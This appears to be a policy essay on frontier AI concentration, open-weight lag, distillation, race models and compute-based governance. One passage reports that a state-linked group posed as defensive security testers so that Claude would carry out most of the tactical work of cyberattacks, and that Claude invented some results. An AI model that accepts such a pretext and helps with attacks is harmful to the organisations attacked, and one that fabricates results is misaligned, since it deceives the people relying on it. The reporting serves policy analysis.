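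The same essay is about whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep this up. The tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To close it, a poorer lab needs something that helps it more than it helps richer labs, because the gap stays the same if every lab becomes twice as efficient.

Better algorithms don't obviously meet that condition. Scarcity pushes poorer labs to find savings, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, reports that its Kimi K3 model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. But finding such improvements requires experiments, which use compute. Some of these improvements also work better at larger scale, and richer labs can pay more for talent. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000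 at DeepSeek.

Poorer labs can also copy methods, and once one lab has shown that something works, others know it is worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But richer labs can also learn from everything poorer labs publish. And even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

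Epoch AI finds distillation more promising. In distillation, a lab trains its own model on answers from a rival's stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 on to smaller models.

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the lab wants the model to do. On a mathematics test, it cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more, but across a broad range of tasks, the evidence suggests a several-fold reduction. Much smaller models also perform much worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 solved 80%, a distilled version with a similar number of active parameters solved 73%, and the smallest distilled version solved 29%. A lab that relies on distillation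 also needs access to a stronger model, which the leading lab can withhold.

Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it admits the evidence is thin. A breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could still change that conclusion.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best way to test that conclusion is to measure the lag. Most studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is roughly a comparison of Chinese and American labs, since Chinese labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap in its index was 8 points, the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag the previous October,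 listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

How far open models appear to lag behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, and measured how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model first did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that R1 reached 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Both lags were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

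A likely reason is that developers of open models train on public test questions or very similar material. But other flaws could make closed models look further ahead than they are. People who run private tests often use third-party hosts for Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, close to the figure from private benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). The newest estimates are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up how long ago a closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

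| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
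| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | About 3 months |

These studies use different tests, so the table can't show a trend by itself. It does show that the followers are still behind, though not by years, despite a tenfold shortage of compute. The lag may still grow. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach as much as nine months because of export controls, China's less developed chips and a crackdown on distillation.

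### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 is the strongest evidence so far that a poorer lab can come close to the leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, placed it within three points of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored even closer to Fable 5 and cost $1.04, only $0.10 more than K3. Moonshot later published K3's weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

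Some observers concluded that China had caught up with the US. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3's results on more specialised tests were mixed. It ranked first for designing web pages, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark on which the best American models approached 90%.

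Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI together tested K3's hacking ability in two exercises, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, counting partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that had been the best open-weight model at this. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which the strongest closed models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

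The other exercise was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

The network had no defenders and had a way in deliberately built into it, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run company. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, but K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. An ordinary user may therefore get more help with hacking from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses. K3 was much less capable than the leading models, though much more capable than any model people could previously download.

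Observers disagree about how much K3 relied on the leaders' models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled it from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out only in June, which left little time for distillation. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models himself, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed relatively little at most. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and estimates that it is at least four months behind the leaders, and most likely six.

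### Catching up and leading

A follower can get within months of the frontier for much less than the leaders spend, partly because the leaders have already paid to find out what works. Lambert gives this as a likely reason why Chinese labs achieve so much with so little capital. Their low costs are therefore a poor guide to what it would cost them to lead, because a lab with nobody ahead of it has to pay for its own failed experiments and has no stronger model to distil.

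A developer also needs enough hardware to serve its customers. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions shortly after K3's release, which Lambert attributes to demand. Other companies with spare hardware can run an open model for the customers Moonshot can't serve, but those companies then earn much of the money, and Moonshot has less to spend on its next model.

Low-cost followers may even reduce the number of leaders. When customers can get last spring's frontier performance at a low price, a lab can charge a premium only for what its newest model does better. In the earlier illustration, if open-weight rivals cut the leaders' margin from $100 billion to $60 billion, three labs can break even at the frontier instead of five. Lambert expects strong open models to squeeze the leading labs' profits and slow their investment, though not enough to topple OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's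 revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter K3 appeared, so the squeeze was not yet severe.

The leading labs' advantage could grow through a feedback loop described by Korinek and Vipra, in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. If each improvement isn't too much harder than the last, the lead keeps widening and the market could end up with a single firm. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to matter more within a few years. The feedback loop would favour labs with plenty of compute, since they can run more copies of their best models as researchers.

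The number of firms at the frontier depends on how far behind the leaders a firm can be and still count. In Artificial Analysis's September results, reprinted in the newsletter The Code, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first and Meta came next, five points behind. In November, Gul counted three American "frontier champions", and the third is most likely Google, which had just released new Gemini 4 models. SpaceXAI, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are mostly three to nine months behind. So two or three companies lead, and about ten are close to what the leaders could do earlier in the year. A government that wants to know what the next model can do has to deal with the two or three leaders, but within months, companies it may have no power over will have models with similar abilities.

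## Why do states claim a say, and does concentration help them?

Governments want a say over frontier models for several reasons, which call for different measures. Fear of accidents leads to safety rules and compensation for victims. Fear of a foreign rival leads to export controls, and sometimes to fewer safety rules so that domestic labs can move faster.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues against most government control of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His main targets are state ownership and central direction of AI, including government shares in labs. He would accept broad taxes and regulations that apply to every industry. His objections are much stronger against some reasons for intervention than others.

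### Harm to outsiders

A lab collects the revenue from its models but doesn't bear all the harm they cause. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples such as environmental damage, the time people spend checking false AI output, and the risk of a catastrophe. Economists call these externalities, a standard argument for state action because a company that doesn't have to pay for a harm tends to spend too little on preventing it.

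An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described the extreme case, in which developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but nobody would be left to hold them liable if that AI wiped out humanity.

After most accidents, courts make whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether this works better than safety rules: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Labs know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But even a company worth a trillion dollars couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and the victim of a cyberattack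 may never learn which model the attacker used.

The main objection to regulating on this ground is that officials who know less than the labs may well write bad rules. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* accepts this objection but weighs it against the weaknesses of liability, and concludes that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone.

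*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests a way to get expert supervision without relying only on officials. The state would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with a single specialised insurer they own jointly. The insurer could inspect its members, charge the riskier ones more and pay for safety research. Insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for accidents, so the scheme helps only if the inspections outweigh that effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

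Competition weakens the fear of disaster further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two labs that are each deciding whether to deploy a powerful system first. If the system fails, both suffer the same ruin, whichever of them deployed it. The cost of ruin therefore cancels out when a lab compares going first with letting its rival go first. In words, the paper's formula for the smallest prize that makes deployment worthwhile is:

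> (cost of deploying + chance of disaster × private penalty) ÷ (chance of success × (1 − 2 × the second lab's share of the prize))

Suppose deploying costs $50 billion, the chance of disaster is 10%, and the second lab would get 20% of the prize. With no penalty, a lab deploys once the prize exceeds about $93 billion, whether a disaster would cost a billion dollars or end civilisation. A $1 trillion penalty that falls only on the lab that deployed raises the threshold to $278 billion. The penalty has to be due before any catastrophe, for instance when a lab deploys a model without an independent safety certificate. Concern for outsiders justifies not only compensation but also safety certification and penalties for skipping it.

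### Help with attacks

Some AI abilities are dangerous because users could do harm with them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude that the work was defensive security testing. Claude then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. It also invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. By March 2026, an attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65.

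This ground justifies testing before release and a period in which only defenders can use the model. Soon after the October 2023 executive order, an article in Lawfare proposed that systems able to find new software flaws should help fix them before hackers get access. More ambitiously, a state could try to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands permanently by restricting exports and the publication of weights.

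In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that the more ambitious plan would fail. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get. AI has no comparable material, the main techniques are public, and open-weight models match the frontier within months. To stop the spread, a state would have to restrict open weights, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the research itself. The next powerful technology would prompt the same demands. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

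Narayanan and Kapoor favor strengthening the likely targets of attacks. Governments could help hospitals and schools find flaws in their systems, pay people who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses. But they need money from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, the US government does badly.

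Much of this argument is compatible with early testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Epoch AI's October estimate puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, and defenders who used that time could fix a lot of software. But a few months of delay can't justify a permanent system of licences for research.

### Rivalry between states

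A government that expects AI to decide military and economic power wants its own labs to stay ahead. It can then justify keeping advanced chips and model weights from rivals, subsidising data centres, and protecting labs against spies.

Thierer replies that the United States leads because private companies could experiment freely, and that copying the central control of authoritarian rivals would lose this advantage. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) gives some historical support. The Soviet Union grew quickly at first, then stagnated because it could not adapt to new technologies. But Frey applies the same warning to concentration in a few large technology companies, so the history doesn't show that leaving the present industry alone is enough. A state can also stop a rival from buying chips without controlling what its own engineers build.

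A more troubling objection is that rivalry increases the danger it is meant to guard against. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. The Trump administration already cites the risk of falling behind when it opposes regulation.

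Supporters of intervention can answer that one country's restraint doesn't end a race if the other keeps going. That is a good reason to slow the rival or negotiate with it, and to protect model weights against theft. But it is a weak reason to drop safety tests at home, because a model that escapes its developers' control would also endanger the country that built it.

### The accountability of private power

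A few unelected companies decide what people can do with a technology that may reshape work, war and public debate. Chesterman writes that the most important points of control are in the hands of "a handful of men". This problem would exist even if the models were perfectly safe. It could justify requiring companies to publish information and explain their decisions, strengthening competition law or, in some proposals, public ownership.

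Thierer's case is strongest here, because the state can also abuse power over AI. He cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Officials with similar influence over a lab could push it to change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get from its models.

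In both examples, officials have wide discretion over a particular company. A law that made every lab publish the same test results would give officials much less to bargain with, especially if courts could review their decisions. Thierer prefers to rely on a market with many models and competing viewpoints for protection. Open-weight models provide some of that variety, but only two or three companies lead at the frontier.

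*Radical Optionality* describes Thierer's alternative as "permissionless innovation", in which the state enforces existing laws and helps industry write voluntary standards. The paper concedes that governments have often struggled to regulate new technologies without doing more harm than good. LawAI, a legal research institute, still argues that the state should now build its capacity to act. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and that its effects are deeply uncertain. On those assumptions, a government should prepare for many outcomes before committing to detailed rules.

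### Few firms, few points of control

Concentration makes some of that preparation easier. An agency with 60 evaluators can assign 20 to each of three labs, but only two to each of 30. Trout's joint insurer would also be easier to set up among a few developers. And when almost everyone uses the same few companies, a government with power over those companies can have influence far beyond its borders.

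In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how this works in finance and on the internet. Economic networks tend to grow around hubs, a few members with far more connections than the rest, because joining the busiest hub is cheapest or most useful. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, started in the 1970s with about 500 firms in 22 countries and by 2016 connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted to make payments efficient, but they also created a network that states could use to exert power.

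A state can use a hub to collect information about everyone who passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and institutions able to use that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union's divided financial regulators could not exploit it as the US Treasury did. The United States could demand data from its internet companies, but had no comparable legal means of making them cut other countries off.

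Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hub in frontier AI is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them. A government could learn a great deal from the labs' records of how customers use their models. It could also block foreigners from using the hub, as the US government briefly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. These powers belong mainly to the United States and China. Concentration leaves most other governments with fewer suppliers and no authority over them.

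Using a chokepoint also encourages people to find a way around it. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Even an unused chokepoint can have this effect. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe and China built their own satellite navigation systems, at great expense, because the United States could have denied them GPS.

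Lost access is probably easier to replace in AI than in banking. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a company that loses Claude can switch to an open-weight model without persuading anyone else to move. The replacement will be a few months behind, which matters a lot for defending a power grid but very little for summarising documents. Cutting off access therefore does the most harm to customers who need the newest model, some of whom are allies.

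### Depending on the firms one regulates

The same concentration leaves the state with few independent sources of expertise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do. Most people who have trained a leading model work or have worked for a leading lab, so a government that wants a second opinion may have to ask a competing lab.

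Deference can turn into regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler held that industries normally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. A company with billions of dollars at stake will also argue its case harder than members of the public who each have little to gain.

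Regulators can come to favor the companies they oversee without being bribed. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who saw that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually starts to equate the public interest with the health of the existing companies. Kahn later headed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares. He decided that abolishing the board was the only way to help passengers.

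The airline case is strong evidence against letting an AI agency control prices or entry, but it gives less reason to reject safety tests. The board decided who could fly where and at what price, so protecting established airlines was almost part of its job. The Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new aircraft as safe, continued after the board closed.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes a less visible kind of influence. When rules depend on data centres and models that a few companies control, those companies help decide what evidence exists and which risks get attention. An outside evaluator who can use a model only through the lab's own interface sees what the lab allows. The paper supports this account with earlier research on auditing, but does not measure how often such influence changes a regulator's decision.

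The state is also a customer. If an army or cybersecurity agency drives away the lab whose best model it uses, it loses a tool, and with two or three suppliers it has few replacements. The state can also threaten to leave, because a large government contract is worth keeping. Dependence weakens the state more when its agencies have built their systems around one model.

When a government is reluctant to hurt a national champion, a company whose success it treats as the country's own, the purpose of its rules can shift from security to industrial aims. Gupta and Reddie point to the export framework for chips and model weights that the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew four months later. The Commerce Department justified the withdrawal by citing the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy, and said little about the weapons risks behind the original rule. In December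 2025 the government allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. The case fits Gupta and Reddie's claim that aims shift in this way, although a change of president and complaints from allies also help to explain it.

A national champion can become too important for its government to let it fail. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for a company taking less care because it expects a government rescue. Chesterman adds that much of the economy now depends on the AI companies' success, so a government that penalizes them severely would also harm its own interests.

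### Do the rules themselves favour incumbents?

Some compliance costs are the same for every company. If testing and reporting cost each lab $100 million a year, a lab with a $20 billion budget would spend 0.5% of it on them. For MiniMax, the same $100 million would equal 71% of the $141 million it spent on research compute in the year to September 2025. Gupta and Reddie argue that large firms can absorb the cost of reporting, secure buildings and dealing with evaluators, while small labs and public-interest researchers often can't.

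They give no figures for these costs or for companies that stayed out of the market because of them. At the frontier, compute is a far greater barrier than paperwork, and a rule that covers only the largest training runs exempts most small developers. Compliance costs seem more likely to hurt companies just behind the leaders, or researchers who need access to restricted models. Chesterman also observes that AI companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice, which casts doubt on the idea that they want regulation as a defence against newcomers.

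Secrecy may protect incumbents more effectively. Followers catch up partly by learning from what leaders publish, so rules that keep methods secret for security reasons make catching up more expensive. According to Chesterman, the US government's voluntary review of frontier models uses classified tests. A lab with security-cleared staff and regular contact with officials could learn what the testers look for sooner than a new company would. This is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of its effect on competition.

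Limiting access to approved partners is a documented practice. After the June 2026 directive, the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for one of the two Anthropic models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other top labs now let the government approve or reject customers for their strongest models. An approved company can use a better model for months before its competitors, and officials have a reason to pick large, familiar organisations.

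Nobody yet knows how much business this moves to incumbents. Intervention can also hurt them. Anthropic had to withdraw both models worldwide because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and this gave every customer who lost access a reason to try another supplier.

### Would fewer labs race more safely?

One argument for accepting concentration is that fewer competitors may take fewer risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

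The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

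Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a better chance of beating its rivals. It also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. With more teams, that second effect counts for less, so each team takes more risk. They stop lowering safety when the two effects balance, at:

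> safety = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The table adds results from the formulas for better-informed teams.

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
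| Only its own | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only its own | 4 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.0% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The last row is an exception because teams that know only their own capability cut corners only when they are weak. With five teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. The percentages come from invented inputs and don't estimate the real risk.

Later work mostly agrees that more competitors make the race riskier. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model of the race and finds that a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety and wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

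But having fewer labs does not necessarily lower the risk. The formula above multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving either has the same effect. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1, and three teams with an enmity of 0.6 face only 44%. A government that merged its labs into one national champion, facing a single foreign champion, might reduce the number of competitors but make them more hostile to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing technology as well as merging teams.

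The distance between competitors may matter too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk, and found that being behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. Reducing ten labs to two wouldn't remove that effect if one of the two were behind. But the participants were individuals playing a simplified game, and a company's board might behave differently.

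The model's most surprising result, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's capabilities, is a poor guide for regulators. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Labs that want to slow down together presumably need a way to check that the others are slowing down too.

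Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out much of what makes concentration a political problem. Teams get their capability by luck instead of buying it with compute, and only the winner can cause harm, so the model ignores the harm a follower could cause by releasing an unsafe open-weight system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. In the model, a team without competitors would choose complete safety, but a real monopolist with investors to satisfy and data centres to pay for could still release a system too early. The model also has no regulator. A government that reduced its labs to one would have to regulate the company that supplied its best AI systems and employed most of the people able to check them.

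## How much can compute providers govern?

A government that doubts a lab's reports about its own work can ask the company that rents the lab its computers. Every large training run leaves evidence in the records of whoever owns the machines, and the five hyperscalers held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. These records are most useful when the owner and the lab are separate companies, which is often not the case.

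### Whose chips the labs use

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab was using in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. Each estimate has a range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range | Who owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
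| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly SpaceX |

Where it can, Epoch AI estimates each lab's chips from the electrical capacity of its data centres. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are in two well-documented sites in Memphis. Google DeepMind has one of the widest because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips, equivalent to about five million H100s, between the lab, cloud customers and products such as search. Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could therefore have had more computing capacity, but Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI.

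Since then, the rental market has become more complicated. SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis sites, and part of the other. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta rents from Google, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. The company that signs a lab's contract may therefore not be the one that runs the data center.

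On the central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48% of the five labs' compute. Most of the other 52% belongs to the labs' own parent companies, so a scheme that relies on compute providers to check labs would have Google, for example, checking its own lab.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are the best place for a government to intervene because they are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and model weights, which are files that anyone can copy for almost nothing. Five of the paper's 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

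"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" lists four properties that make compute useful for governance. Compute is *detectable* because frontier training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is *excludable* because people can be denied access to the chips, and *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and hours. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few companies dominate several steps.

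A government could use these properties to monitor AI development, for example with an international registry of chips or mandatory reports of large training runs. It could steer compute towards projects it considers beneficial. It could enforce limits through hardware, with chips that cannot join clusters above a certain size or training runs that need the consent of several parties. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be wise, and some still need basic research.

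Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium seems weaker when chips are considered, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing the two. But a country needs fissile material for every bomb it builds, while a model needs a huge cluster only once, for training. Afterwards, people can copy the weights and run them on far less hardware. Control over chips can therefore delay the next frontier model, but it does little to restrict one whose weights are already public.

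In the same paper, Sastry and colleagues warn that these powers could be dangerous. Monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and a switch that turns off any large cluster gives a lot of power to whoever holds it. They would leave small-scale compute alone and reserve hardware controls for harms that a state has to prevent in advance.

### Four jobs for a provider

Somebody at the data centre has to carry out most of these ideas. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do this, and assess how much of the work providers could already do in 2024.

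| Job | What the provider would do | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect buildings, networks and stored weights | Against opportunists, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Keeping records | Log who used how much compute, and when | Yes, and mostly done already for billing |
| Verifying | Check identities, the type of job and the amount of compute | Probably, but not which data or safety tests a lab used |
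| Enforcing | Slow, suspend or end access | For a whole account, but not for a particular model |

A dishonest customer can hardly falsify how many chips it rented, because the provider counts them, but it can invent a name or disguise its location. To verify identities, Heim and colleagues suggest the checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. These checks would be too expensive to run on ordinary cloud users, but they are practical here because so few customers ask for a frontier-scale cluster.

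Recognising a training run is harder than counting chips. In 2024 such a run would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, communicating with each other in characteristic patterns and sending little traffic to the outside internet. Researchers have trained software to classify computing jobs from this kind of data, with 95% accuracy on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT.

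Software with a low error rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it must report, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It finds nine or ten of the reportable runs but also wrongly flags about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high, and conditions in real data centres are messier than in the researchers' tests. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare in advance what they are running, so that the software only has to pick out declarations that look false.

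Providers are similarly limited in enforcement. They can cut off an account, but they can't single out one dangerous model among several, because they don't look inside their customers' jobs. A cloud company does know which model it is running when it hosts a lab's model and sells access to it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Epoch AI guesses that hosting of this kind would add about 25% to its estimate of OpenAI's compute.

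Enforcement can also happen before the work begins. The law could forbid a provider to hand over a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Refusing a new job disrupts much less than shutting down a service that millions of people use.

### What a rental bill reveals

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days. The number of operations is:

> chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

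An H100's peak is just under 10^15 operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% of peak speed, the job would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the US government. At $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $86 million.

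The bill shows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but not that they ran at 40% of full speed. At full speed, the same chips would have performed 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is over both thresholds. At a quarter of full speed, they would have performed about 4 × 10^25, which is below the American one. From billing data alone, the provider knows only that the customer could have crossed the American threshold. Readings of power use and network traffic would narrow the range.

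The number of operations also depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 40% of the higher peak would give 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The executive order counted operations in both formats, so a lab's choice of format could put it above or below the American threshold for the same bill.

Bills are much better for ruling customers out. A customer who rents 500 of these chips for 90 days can't reach even the European threshold in either format. A provider can therefore ignore almost all its customers and look closely at the rest.

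### What the count misses

If the customer in the example divided the work equally among seven providers, each would see less than 10^25 FLOP. Splitting a single training run this way would slow it down, because the chips constantly exchange results. It is easier to do pre-training at one provider and post-training at another. Labs also use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so none of them can work out its total compute use. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard format, which would let a regulator add up each customer's use across providers.

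According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own compute figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. This is probably the best argument for giving compute providers a role in governance, because their records, though imperfect, offer a second figure from a company that didn't train the model.

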